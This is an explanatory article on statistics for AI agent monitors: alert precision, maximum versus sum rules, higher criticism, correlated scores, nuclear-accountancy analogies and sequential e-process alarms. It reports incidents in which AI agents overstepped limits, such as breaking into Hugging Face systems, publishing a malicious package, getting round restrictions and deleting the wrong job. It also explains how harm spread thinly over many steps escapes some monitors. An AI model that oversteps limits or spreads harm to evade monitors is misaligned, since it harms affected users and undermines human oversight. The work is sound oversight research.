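An alert count alone can't show how much harm the monitor missed. The share of trajectories that a monitor flags equals tb + f(1 − b), which depends on three unknowns. If OpenAI's total was 30 million trajectories and 500 of the alerts were real, the monitor could have caught all of 500 harmful trajectories or 1% of 50,000, and the alert count would be the same.

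A low alert count can indicate a high miss rate. If the example company raised its threshold until it flagged only one harmless trajectory in 30,000, its monitor would catch about 2% of harmful ones. OpenAI's monitor may be far better, but its alert count isn't evidence of that.

Unflagged trajectories look reassuring because, as Axelsson also worked out, nearly everything a detector passes over is harmless when harm is rare, however bad the detector is. If the example company switched its monitor off, 99.99% of its unflagged trajectories would still be harmless. At the stricter setting, the monitor lowers the share of harmful trajectories among the unflagged only from one in 10,000 to one in 16,000.

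Evidence about missed incidents has to come from somewhere other than the flags. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked, which the company noticed only while assembling records for an outside investigator. OpenAI now further reviews a random 5% of the activity that its first automated screen clears, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A monitor also has to be running to catch anything. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports that the incident began in internal tests where OpenAI's monitors for such behaviour were not active.

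### When thousands of wasted audits are worth it

One can object that precision is the wrong measure. If catching one catastrophe saves more money than thousands of audits cost, a company should not care that nearly all of those audits find nothing.

In medicine, *decision curve analysis* makes this trade-off explicit. It uses the risk at which a patient would want to act to compare the harm of a missed disease with the harm of an unnecessary treatment. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives an example with a 5% threshold, at which an untreated disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. By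 the same reasoning, a company that audits flags with a precision of one in 270 is treating a missed harm as at least 270 times as bad as an audit.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer's hour costs $100. Finding one harmful trajectory then costs about $27,000 at the stricter threshold and $90,000 at the looser one. If each find averts a loss of $1 million, the objection is right, because both costs are far below the loss averted. Reviewers could even ignore the monitor and open trajectories at random, which takes 10,000 audits per find, and still break even.

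But finding one more harmful trajectory by loosening the threshold costs more than the average find. Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one adds 50 flags a day and catches one more harmful trajectory every 33 days, so each extra find takes about 1,670 audits and costs $167,000. If one harmful trajectory in 100 would cost the company $10 million and the rest $1,000 each, the average harm is about $101,000. The stricter threshold then pays for itself comfortably, and the looser one appears to when judged by its average cost. But the extra audits cost more than they save, so the company should keep the stricter threshold.

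The benefit of an audit should include only the harm it can still prevent, and an offline monitor flags actions after they have happened. If reviewers recognise half of the harmful trajectories they open, and late discovery prevents a fifth of the damage, the break-even point rises from $27,000 to $270,000 of damage per harmful trajectory. Audits may also prevent the same harm from happening again, but that benefit is harder to price.

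The objection is about how many reviewers the company should pay for. Once it has ten, they can audit 60 trajectories a day, however bad a catastrophe would be. If two monitors each raise 60 flags a day, the one with higher precision finds more harmful trajectories with the same staff.

A false flag is less disruptive when nobody has to stop for it, as when Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks an action and the agent tries another way. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system stops the agent and calls for a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. At the classifier's 0.4% false-positive rate, and assuming independent errors, a harmless run would reach 20 wrong blocks after about 5,000 calls on average, so false flags would still take up people's time in very long runs.

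*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security. Acting on every signal is costly, but a detector is useless if its signals are ignored. The paper proposes policies based on waiting before responding, which can help because further signals add evidence. In the example, a second flag from an independent source would raise the chance of harm from one in 270 to about one in eight.

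### Overreach and attack

These calculations treat "harmful" as one category, but the harmful actions that reviewers confirm can have different causes. Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and do more than the user would approve, or it may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. It may follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a file or web page. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice. In one overeager case, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name.

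Careless overreach appears to be far more common than deliberate attack. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's offline monitoring caught the model getting around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than one in 500,000. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions. The true rates may be higher, since these figures include only what the monitors caught.

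The definition of harm can change precision more than any improvement to the monitor. Suppose that one in 200 of the example company's trajectories contains overreach, one in 100,000 contains a deliberate attack, and the monitor flags 37% of each. The company gets about 12 flags a day. One flag in six is true if overreach counts as harm, but only one in 3,200 is true if the definition is limited to deliberate attacks. A company that reports "precision of 16%" without defining harm could leave readers believing that its monitor is good at finding attacks, when nearly every true flag was for careless overreach.

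The true-positive rate may also differ between the two. Anthropic tuned its coding agent's classifier on overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those. Even there, reviewers can disagree about what the user authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the system on 128 requests written to leave an action's target, reach or risk unclear. The paper found a miss rate well above Anthropic's figure of 17%, partly because the classifier does not check some file edits.

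Overreach can be as serious a problem as hostile intent. Anthropic judged that the models in its four incidents pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, and it found no sign that they had any other goal. Yet one of them published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. A company that audits only runs that show signs of hostile intent could miss a case like that, so it needs to record severity separately from motive.

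## Harm spread thinly over many steps, and when adding up weak suspicion finds it

The maximum rule works when a single step reveals the harm. An agent that repeatedly edits one more file than its task requires may never take such a step, and the pattern may show up only in the total. Similarly, it can take thousands of tosses to reveal that a coin is slightly loaded.

### Two kinds of harm under two rules

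Suppose that the example company rescales its monitor's scores so that harmless steps average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that these scores are independent and follow a bell curve. It can apply either the maximum rule or the sum rule to its 2,000-step trajectories, and it sets the threshold for each rule so that 1% of harmless trajectories are flagged.

- Under the maximum rule, the limit is again about 5 false flags per million steps, which puts the threshold at a step score of 4.42.
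- Under the sum rule, the total of 2,000 independent scores has a standard deviation of √2,000, or 44.7. A bell curve goes more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average 1% of the time, so the threshold is a total of 104.

Now take a diffuse attack that raises the scores of 200 steps by 0.5 each.

- The average total rises from 0 to 100. The threshold of 104 is only 0.09 standard deviations above that, so the sum rule catches 46% of such trajectories.
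- A raised step reaches 4.42 only if chance alone would have taken it to 3.92, which happens 45 times in a million. The 200 raised steps together have a 0.9% chance of a flag, and so do the 1,800 others. The maximum rule therefore catches about 2%, hardly more than the 1% it flags when there is no harm at all.

A concentrated attack that raises a single step by 6 reverses the result.

- The harmful step reaches 4.42 unless chance pulls it down by more than 1.58, so the maximum rule catches 94%.
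- The average total rises from 0 to 6, which leaves the threshold 2.19 standard deviations away. The sum rule catches 1.4%.

The sum rule depends only on the total suspicion the harm adds, however it is spread across the steps. It catches half of harmful trajectories when the harm adds 104 points and 90% when it adds 161. The maximum rule depends mostly on the highest score any single step gets.

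Length also affects the two rules differently. If harm always raised a tenth of the steps by 0.5, the sum rule would catch 11% of 500-step trajectories, 46% of 2,000-step ones and 98% of 8,000-step ones, because the harm's contribution to the total grows in proportion to length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of length. But if harm added 100 points regardless of length, the extra harmless steps would only add chance variation, and the catch rate would fall from 46% at 2,000 steps to 11% at 8,000. The maximum rule would still catch 90% of 8,000-step trajectories in which one step was raised by 6.

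### Between one step and two hundred

The sum rule and the maximum rule can both miss harm most of the time. Suppose harm raises the suspicion scores of 30 steps by 2 points each. The total rises by 60, so the sum rule catches only 16% of such trajectories. The maximum rule catches 22%, since few of the 30 steps reach 4.42. A third rule, which flags any trajectory with eight or more steps scoring above 3, catches 47%. A harmless trajectory has an average of 2.7 steps above 3 and has eight or more only 0.7% of the time.

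| Harm in a 2,000-step trajectory | Maximum rule | Sum rule | Eight or more steps above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step raised by 6 | 94% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 30 steps raised by 2 | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| 200 steps raised by 0.5 | 2% | 46% | 3% |

Each rule wins on one row and does poorly on the others, and a company doesn't know in advance which row it will face.

Statisticians have worked out how weak a thinly spread signal can be before every possible test misses it. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) builds on Yuri Ingster's results for n independent scores, of which a share n^(−β) is raised by a fixed amount, so a larger β means fewer raised scores. In the paper, the signal counts as sparse when β is between ½ and 1. In a 2,000-step trajectory, harm is therefore sparse if it raises the scores of fewer than √2,000, or about 45, steps, and dense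 if it raises more.

For sparse harm, they write the size of the increase as √(2r log n), where log is the natural logarithm and r measures strength. As n grows, the best possible test separates harmful from harmless sets almost perfectly if r is above a certain value, and does no better than guessing if r is below it. This value, the detection boundary, is

- β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))^2, when β is between ¾ and 1.

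The maximum rule's own boundary is (1 − √(1 − β))^2 over the whole sparse range. The rule is therefore as good as any test when β is at least ¾, which for 2,000 steps means about seven raised steps or fewer. With more raised steps, better tests exist. Donoho and Jin also show that a classic method, which adds up the logarithms of the scores' p-values, fails throughout the sparse range. (A score's p-value is the chance that a harmless step would score at least as high.) With up to about √n raised steps, the harm adds too little to any total to stand out from chance variation.

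Donoho and Jin's alternative, higher criticism, takes its name from a story the statistician John Tukey told in class. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed measuring how far the share of significant results exceeds the expected share, in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin calculate this excess at every cutoff within a range and take the largest. For a trajectory, this means counting the steps that score above 2, above 2.5, above 3 and so on, and finding which count is most surprising.

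For weaker signals, the best cutoff is twice the amount by which harm raises a score, because harmless scores that high are so rare that a few harmful ones stand out. In a simulation with a million scores, Donoho and Jin raised 1,000 of them by about 2.04. About 23 harmless scores and 21 harmful ones should exceed a cutoff of 4.07, so the harm nearly doubles the count. A test based on that cutoff would catch about 91% of such cases with 1% false alarms, while the sum rule would catch 39% and the maximum rule 17%. Higher criticism loses some of this advantage because it has to search for the cutoff.

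Higher criticism reaches the detection boundary everywhere in the sparse range, and using it doesn't require knowing how many scores the harm raised or by how much. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) notes that it is also optimal for dense harm, so in theory one test covers both. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, prove the same optimality for a broad class of score distributions, not only normal ones. But a monitor that gives each step several scores, say for deception and for data access, may be a harder case. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to reach the limit there.

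These results are about very large n, and 2,000 steps is not very large. With 21 raised steps, the maximum rule's boundary is an increase of 1.43 points, but the rule catches only 16% of such trajectories even when the increase is 2 points. Donoho and Jin warn that the required sample size can become enormous close to the boundary.

Higher criticism also has a problem in short runs. On harmless data, its largest values come mostly from the single smallest p-value, and the chance that this p-value pushes the statistic above t is roughly 1/t^2. To keep false flags to 1%, a company would need a threshold of at least 10. The diffuse attack above produces an average excess of less than 2 at any cutoff, so the test would almost never catch it. To fix this, Donoho and Jin suggest ignoring p-values below 1/n, which they found valuable in samples of moderate size. In a 2,000-step trajectory, however,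 this means ignoring any step that scores above 3.29, including the one step that carries a concentrated attack.

For trajectories of this length, a company can get most of the benefit more simply by running both the maximum rule and the sum rule, each with half the allowance for false flags. It would then catch about 92% of the trajectories with one step raised by 6 and about 37% of those with 200 steps raised by 0.5. These rates are 2 and 9 percentage points lower, respectively, than if the company used only the better rule for each case with the full allowance. Adding a test that counts the steps above 3 would cover the middle row of the table, with a similar drop in detection.

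### A correlation of one in a hundred

All these figures for the sum rule assume that harmless scores vary independently. Suppose instead that any two harmless scores in the same trajectory have a correlation of 0.01, which is far too weak to notice in a plot of one step's score against another's. This could happen if each trajectory had its own offset, added to all its scores, and these offsets had a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

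The variance of a total is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. The variances of the 2,000 steps add up to 2,000. The steps form 3,998,000 ordered pairs, each with a covariance of 0.01, which adds 39,980. The variance of the total therefore rises from 2,000 to 41,980, a factor of about 21, and its standard deviation rises from 44.7 to 205.

If the company kept its threshold at 104, it would flag 31% of harmless trajectories. It has to raise the threshold to 477 to bring that back down to 1%. The diffuse attack still adds only 100 points, about half a standard deviation, so the sum rule now catches about 3% of trajectories with the attack instead of 46%.

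Averaging cancels out errors that differ from step to step, but it doesn't reduce an error shared by all the steps. The attack raises the run's average score by 0.05, which is half the standard deviation of the shared offset. If the scores were independent, the company could make up for a weak signal by watching longer runs, but here the catch rate would stay below 4% even for a run of unlimited length. The average of the 2,000 correlated scores has the same variance as an average of about 95 independent ones.

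The maximum rule hardly notices the correlation, since an offset of 0.1 makes little difference to a step raised by 6.

Some correlation of this kind is almost certain in practice, for the same reasons that false flags cluster in some runs. A company can measure the effect without comparing pairs of steps. It computes the variance of the suspicion totals across harmless trajectories of equal length, then divides it by the variance expected if the steps were independent. With a correlation of 0.01 and 2,000 steps, the ratio is 21, which is large enough to detect with a few dozen trajectories.

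Setting the threshold on whole harmless trajectories, as described earlier, also avoids the extra false flags. It would give a threshold near 477 even if nobody knew about the correlation, but it can't restore the lost detection.

### What a baseline recovers

To get detection back, the company has to predict the offset and subtract it. If offsets come partly from the type of task, it can calculate the usual average score for server repairs, for invoices and so on, and judge each trajectory against its own kind. How much this helps depends on how much of the variation between trajectories the baseline explains:

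| Share of the offset's variance removed | Diffuse attacks the sum rule catches |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 99% | 39% |
| All of it | 47% |

A baseline that explains half of the variation barely helps, because the offset is so large relative to the harm. The sum rule becomes useful again only when the baseline is very good.

Correcting for the offset doesn't necessarily take much data. If the offset came entirely from the task, subtracting the total of one earlier harmless run of the same task would raise detection to 23%, and subtracting the average of ten would raise it to 43%. But other runs can't be used to estimate an offset specific to one run, such as the effect of an unusually alarming log file that the agent keeps quoting.

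Naagarajan and Streif provide some evidence that task baselines matter. They scored runs by how far the agent's text was from the text of successful runs. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.69 on airline bookings and 0.61 on retail orders, but only 0.55 when they pooled the two. One would expect this drop if each kind of task had its own usual score, although differences in failure rates between tasks could also contribute.

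Baselines also go out of date. When Naagarajan and Streif made the agent's choices more random, the AUROC of a detector based on the agent's internal activations fell from 0.82 to 0.79 with the old baseline, and a new baseline brought it back to 0.81. These changes are small, but the detector uses the maximum rule. Drift would affect a sum rule more, because a drift of 0.05 points in every step would add as much to the total as the diffuse attack does.

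The company could also use the early part of a run as a baseline for the rest. If all 200 harmful steps fall in the second half, comparing the halves cancels the offset and catches 47%. If the harm is spread evenly over the run, the comparison also cancels the harm, and the company catches no more than it would by chance.

### How nuclear inspectors look for a slow loss

Inspectors of nuclear material have dealt with the same problem for decades. A plant that processes plutonium could lose a large amount at once or a little at a time over a year, and the inspectors have to distinguish either kind of loss from measurement error.

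They draw up a balance for a given area of the plant over a given period. They take the stock at the start, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the measured stock at the end. The difference is called the "material unaccounted for". Without losses or errors it would be zero, but every measurement has some error, so it varies around zero. In 1981, Avenhaus and Jaech considered dividing one large balance into many smaller ones in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*. A plant that calculates its balance every week has a series of 52 differences a year, much as a monitored agent has a series of step scores.

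Weekly balances look like an obvious improvement, because each covers less material and has a smaller error. Against a slow loss, however, they don't help. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, give the exact result, which they credit to work Avenhaus published in 1986. An inspector sees n balance differences with normally distributed errors, which may be correlated. An operator who wants to divert a fixed total amount M divides it among the periods in whatever way is hardest to detect. The inspector wants the test with the best guaranteed chance of detection, whatever the division, for a given false-alarm rate. That test adds up all n differences and ignores how they are distributed. Its detection probability is

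Φ(M/√V − z),

where V is the variance of the sum, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z depends on the false-alarm rate (2.33 for 1%). The sum of the differences is simply the balance for the whole year, so all the intermediate stocktaking drops out.

The formula also gives the sum rule's results for agents, which are 46% with M = 100 and V = 2,000, and 3% with V = 41,980. No other way of combining positively correlated scores like these can guarantee more than the sum rule against every possible division of the same total.

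The sum rule's worst-case guarantee doesn't make it the best rule in every case. If all 100 points fell on one step, the maximum rule would be certain to catch the harm, while the sum rule would catch it only 46% of the time. The theorem also requires a fixed total. Inspectors have one because Avenhaus and Zamir assume that any diversion below a critical mass is worthless to the operator. An agent's harm has no such minimum. A serious leak might add 100 points of suspicion or only 6, and at 6 the sum rule guarantees only a 1.4% chance of detection.

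The theorem also assumes that the operator fixes the plan at the start and the inspector decides only at the end. When a late discovery is worse than an early one, Avenhaus and Zamir find that the inspector should also be ready to raise an alarm partway through, so frequent balances help speed up detection even if they don't improve the guarantee.

Inspectors also ran into correlated errors. A scale that reads 1% too high does so every week, so the error accumulates in the total. Gupta (1983), in *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure*, compared tests on simulated data from a reprocessing plant, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. A single test on the total after 35 periods caught 52% of losses of a certain size. When the errors in measuring the flow of material were about five times larger, it caught 9%. Under the workshop's parameters,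 systematic error, which stays the same from period to period, made up about 97% of the variance of the total even in the easier case. Without it, the same test would have caught the loss almost every time. Avenhaus (1987), in *On the Effect of Systematic Errors in Near Real Time Accountancy*, called the influence of such errors decisive.

One test in the workshop worked well even with the larger measurement errors. It uses earlier periods' differences to predict each new one, then adds up the deviations from these predictions. The predictions act as a baseline, which removes most of the constant error. This test caught between 87% and practically all of the losses, while the test on the total caught 9% of the same losses. But these losses lasted only 5 or 10 of the 35 periods. Gupta notes that the test can't detect a uniform loss that continues through every period, because the baseline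 then includes the loss. For the same reason, a company that compares an agent with its own past behaviour can't detect misbehaviour that has continued at a steady rate from the start.

More frequent balances can make a particular test less effective. When Gupta's workshop spread the loss over 40 to 200 days, this test caught about 25% with daily balances and up to 78% with balances every ten days, because each longer period already combined several days of losses. *Material Balance Areas and Frequencies For Large Reprocessing Plants* likewise notes that frequent balances over small areas each have small errors, but a trickle of losses remains hard to detect.

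Monitoring agents differs from accounting for material in one way that may favour the company. Matter is conserved, so the weekly differences add up exactly to the yearly one, and the weekly books contain no extra evidence about the total. A monitor that reads an agent's steps more closely, however, may notice things it would miss in a quick reading of the whole trajectory. Splitting a run into smaller pieces can therefore improve the scores, though not the method of adding them up.

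### Which rule works on recorded agent runs

There is little direct evidence yet on how to combine step scores from real agents. The broadest comparison comes from Naagarajan and Streif, who scored each step by how far the model's internal activations were from their average in successful runs. They had chosen the maximum rule in advance, on the reasoning that a run is only as normal as its least normal step. Afterwards they compared it on 13 datasets with the average of all steps, the average of the three highest, and the last step alone. The maximum was best or tied for best on only 3 of the 13. Six of the ten datasets for which they print AUROC figures show the range of results:

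| Task and model | Runs | Maximum | Average | Top three | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail service, Llama 8B | 165 | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.710 |
| Same, with a different simulated customer | 150 | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.725 | 0.596 |
| School mathematics, Qwen 7B | 1,319 | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| School mathematics, Qwen 32B | 300 | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.656 |
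| Financial questions, Llama 8B | 191 | 0.726 | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.758 |
| Financial questions, Mistral 24B | 191 | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.749 | 0.690 |

No rule is consistently best across the ten printed datasets, with the maximum and the top three each coming first on three, and the average and the last step each on two. Naagarajan and Streif's explanation largely matches the theory. They say that a wrong answer in mathematics mildly disturbs several steps, so pooling a few high scores helps. On the customer-service tasks, the agent usually fails at one point, by giving up, and the maximum works better. The top three beat the maximum by a statistically significant margin on three datasets, but the gains were small, and the largest difference in the table favours the maximum.

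The choice of rule can also decide which monitor looks better. On one mathematics dataset, the activation score reached 0.631 with the maximum, below the 0.669 of a text-based score, but matched it at 0.669 with the last step. Naagarajan and Streif kept the maximum for their main results, because picking a rule after seeing which one repairs a bad result would have biased the comparison. A company that tries several rules on the same test runs and keeps the best one introduces the same bias, and should confirm its choice on fresh runs.

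These results are weak evidence about the diffuse attack. The runs contain failures rather than attacks, and the examples that Naagarajan and Streif describe in detail have between one and five steps. Adding up scores helps most when there are many steps, so it can't help much with five. AUROC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a company with few reviewers needs a very strict one. If the scores of failed and successful runs followed bell curves of equal width, even the highest AUROC in the table, 0.853, would mean catching only about 20% of failures while flagging 1% of successful runs.

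Real runs also differ in length. If scores range from 0 to 100, a plain total mostly measures how long a run was. Using the average instead flags too many short runs, because the average varies more when there are fewer steps. If the company sets a threshold on the average that flags 1% of harmless 2,000-step runs, the same threshold would flag 41% of harmless 20-step runs, assuming independent scores. Subtracting the average score of a harmless step from each step's score and dividing the total by the square root of the number of steps puts short and long runs on the same scale, as long as the scores are independent. If they aren't, the company needs a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

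### Harm that leaves no trace in any single score

Every rule so far combines scores that the monitor has already assigned to individual steps. Some harm, however, may lie only in how the steps fit together. If each step gets the same score it would have received in a harmless run, the maximum, the sum and higher criticism give the same result with or without the harm, and more data would not help.

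*TRACE* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find all patients with Huntington's disease and email their details to a named doctor. The agent searches the patient records, looks up doctors and sends the email. Clinics do each of these things every day. The harm is that identifiable medical data leaves the clinical system without anyone checking consent or the recipient's role. A monitor can detect this only by connecting the search to the email.

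The paper also measured how well monitors handle such cases, using 500 long transcripts sorted by where the evidence of harm lay. In one group, no single passage of any transcript was unsafe. The paper's condensing method classified 69.5% of this group correctly and caught 61% of the unsafe transcripts. A monitor that took notes as it read classified 49.6% correctly and caught 33% of the unsafe ones. It may have dropped early details from its notes before later ones showed why they mattered.

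A model trained in the ordinary way to classify complete transcripts did about as badly as the note-taking monitor, so access to the whole transcript wasn't enough by itself. The trained model classified 51.5% of transcripts correctly and caught 35% of the unsafe ones. The condensing method wrongly judged the Huntington's example safe. The results come from one model and one benchmark, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other agents.

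The paper predicts that monitors which combine step scores will struggle with this group because no step crosses the unsafe threshold. That reasoning applies to the maximum rule, but the sum rule doesn't need any single step to cross a threshold. If each of the patient-data steps scored slightly above normal, enough of them would raise the total noticeably. The paper did not test a sum of step scores, so it is unknown how much of this harm such a sum would miss.

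A step's score also depends on what the monitor is given. If it is given only the email, the step looks like a message to a doctor. If its input also shows that the attachment came from a search of patient records, it can give that step a high score, and the maximum rule works again. The right context can therefore let a monitor detect, in a single step, some harm that seems to lie only in the combination of steps.

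The company could extend this idea by scoring pairs of steps, but a trajectory of 2,000 steps contains 1,999,000 pairs. To flag only 1% of harmless trajectories, the monitor could allow about 5 false flags per billion pairs, which would raise the threshold from 4.42 to 5.73. The monitor would catch 61% of harmful pairs whose scores are raised by 6, compared with 94% of single harmful steps raised by the same amount. If it scored only pairs in which a later step uses something from an earlier one, and each step had five such links, there would be about 10,000 pairs and the catch rate would be 89%.

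Scoring pairs of steps catches only harm that someone has thought of as a pair. The same trajectory contains 1.3 billion combinations of three steps, and no such list can cover harm that builds up over a dozen. To catch that harm, a monitor has to read the whole trajectory, but Yang and colleagues found, as did Martin and Roger, that monitors that do this become less accurate as transcripts get longer.

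## Alarms that hold their error rate while the agent is still running

The sum rule produces a result only after a run ends, when a harmful agent has already done its damage. The company would rather check the total after every step and stop the agent as soon as the total looks too high, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

If scores are independent, a harmless 2,000-step run has a 1% chance of ending with a total more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average. If the company applied the same 2.33-standard-deviation limit to the running total after every step, roughly 16% of harmless runs would cross it at some point. If the run never ended, that figure would rise to 100%, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

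Scientists make the same mistake when they keep collecting data until a result is significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reports that William Feller noticed it in 1940 in research on extrasensory perception, and that Francis Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The paper also cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

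Bonferroni's correction would keep the false alarms at 1%, but it treats the 2,000 checks as if they had little in common, even though each total includes almost all the same steps as the one before. The correction would cut the sum rule's detection of the diffuse attack from 46% to 2 or 3%. A test designed for repeated checking loses much less detection.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published such a test in 1945, and factories used it to inspect their products. The inspector compares two hypotheses, that the batch is good and that it is bad. After each item, the inspector calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of everything seen so far if the batch is bad, divided by its probability if the batch is good. A high enough ratio rejects the batch, a low enough one accepts it, and anything in between means inspecting another item. To reject at most a share α of good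 batches and accept at most a share β of bad ones, the two limits are approximately

(1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α).

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same two error rates needs fewer items on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

To apply this to an agent, suppose the monitor marks any step that looks slightly odd. A mark alone does not trigger a review. The monitor marks 5% of steps in harmless runs and 20% in harmful runs, and each step is marked independently of the others. A marked step multiplies the likelihood ratio by 20/5, or 4, and an unmarked step multiplies it by 80/95, or 0.84. With α at 1% and β at 10%, the company stops the agent when the ratio reaches 90 and clears it when the ratio falls to 0.10.

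Wald's test would clear the agent after fourteen unmarked steps in a row, even if 1,986 steps were still to come. The test assumes that a batch is good or bad from the first item to the last, but an agent can start to misbehave at any point. The company should therefore drop the lower limit, which clears the agent, keep the upper one and go on watching.

### Evidence that starts at 1

What remains is a running likelihood ratio that starts at 1 and raises an alarm if it ever reaches 1/α. For a 1% limit on false alarms, it must reach 100. Here is a run in which the monitor marks five of the first 13 steps:

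| Step | Marked? | Multiply by | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | Yes | 4 | 3.4 |
| 3–4 | No | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| 5 | Yes | 4 | 9.6 |
| 6–7 | No | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| 8 | Yes | 4 | 27 |
| 9–10 | No | 0.71 | 19 |
| 11 | Yes | 4 | 77 |
| 12 | No | 0.84 | 65 |
| 13 | Yes | 4 | 259 |

The alarm sounds at step 13 with a 1% limit on false alarms. With a 5% limit, it would have sounded at step 8, when the evidence passed 20. A single mark is weak evidence, since about half of all harmless 13-step runs contain at least one.

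The limit holds because the evidence in a harmless run doesn't grow on average. Each harmless step has a 5% chance of multiplying it by 4 and a 95% chance of multiplying it by about 0.842, so the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842, which is 1 apart from rounding. If we took a large number of harmless runs and froze the evidence in each one when it first reached 100 or more, the average over all the runs would still be 1. At most 1% of the runs can reach 100, because a larger share would bring the average above 1 even if the evidence in every other run were zero. The same argument works for any α and for runs of any length. Jean Ville proved the general result, now known as Ville's inequality, in 1939.

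Statisticians call this kind of running total an e-process. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. An e-process extends this to data that keep arriving, and its average under that hypothesis stays at or below 1 whenever one stops. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as gambling. A player starts with one unit of money and bets at fair odds that the run is harmful. If the run is harmless, no betting strategy can reliably make money, so a player who has turned 1 into 100 has good evidence that the run is harmful.

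Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this type in *Learn then Bet*. It learns which combinations of simple signs, such as a repeated action followed by a tool error, should count as a mark, and bets on how often they occur. They tried it on a small coding agent that solved 18.3% of its problems. The monitor stopped many runs that would have failed, which saved 34% of the tokens and raised the success rate among the remaining runs to 21.6%. It also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. These percentages would fit 3 wrongly stopped runs out of 22, in which case the true rate could be from about 3% to 35%.

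### What early stopping costs

An e-process can also use the scores themselves. Suppose the diffuse attack is spread evenly over the run, raising the average score by 0.05. The matching likelihood ratio reaches 100 in only about 24% of such runs, while the sum rule catches 46% at the end of the run.

Much of this loss comes from the threshold of 100, which protects against false alarms in a run of unlimited length. Over 2,000 steps, only about 0.2% of harmless runs reach it, although the company was willing to accept 1%. If the company lowered the threshold to about 40, the false alarm rate would rise to that 1% and the alarm would catch about 41% of attacks. Being able to stop an agent partway through would then lower detection by only 5 percentage points.

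The threshold of 1/α also holds the error rate only if we know exactly how harmless runs behave. If each run has its own small offset, enough to give any two of its scores a correlation of 0.01, the evidence in harmless runs no longer averages 1. About a quarter of harmless runs would reach a threshold of 100, instead of at most 1%.

Both problems have the remedy described earlier, which is to set the threshold on whole harmless trajectories.

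### E-valuator

*E-valuator* combines a likelihood ratio with a threshold measured in this way. It works with any verifier, meaning a model that scores an agent's progress after each step. A user needs past trajectories with the verifier's scores and a label for whether each run succeeded. The method then has two stages:

- It uses half of the trajectories to learn the likelihood ratio. For each step number, a simple classifier (logistic regression) takes all the scores up to that step and estimates the probability of failure. Dividing the odds of failure by the overall odds of failure in the data gives the ratio.
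- It runs the learned ratio over the successful trajectories in the other half and sets the threshold from the highest value in each. With probability 1 − δ, at most a share α of future successful runs will cross it.

The second stage limits false alarms however bad the learned ratio is. A poor ratio costs detection instead.

If there are fewer than log δ / log(1 − α) successful trajectories for the second stage, the method sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. In the paper's experiments, α is 90% of the permitted false-alarm rate and δ is 10%, which keeps their sum within the limit. With this split, a limit of 1% requires at least 765 successful trajectories.

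The experiments covered three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three of general, medical and professional questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Two of the agents used tools, and the third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70 (0.5 is guessing). E-valuator kept within the permitted false-alarm rate on all six datasets. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, the results were:

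| Method | Failed runs caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's own probability, no calibration | 84% | 60% |
| Learned ratio with a version of the 1/α threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

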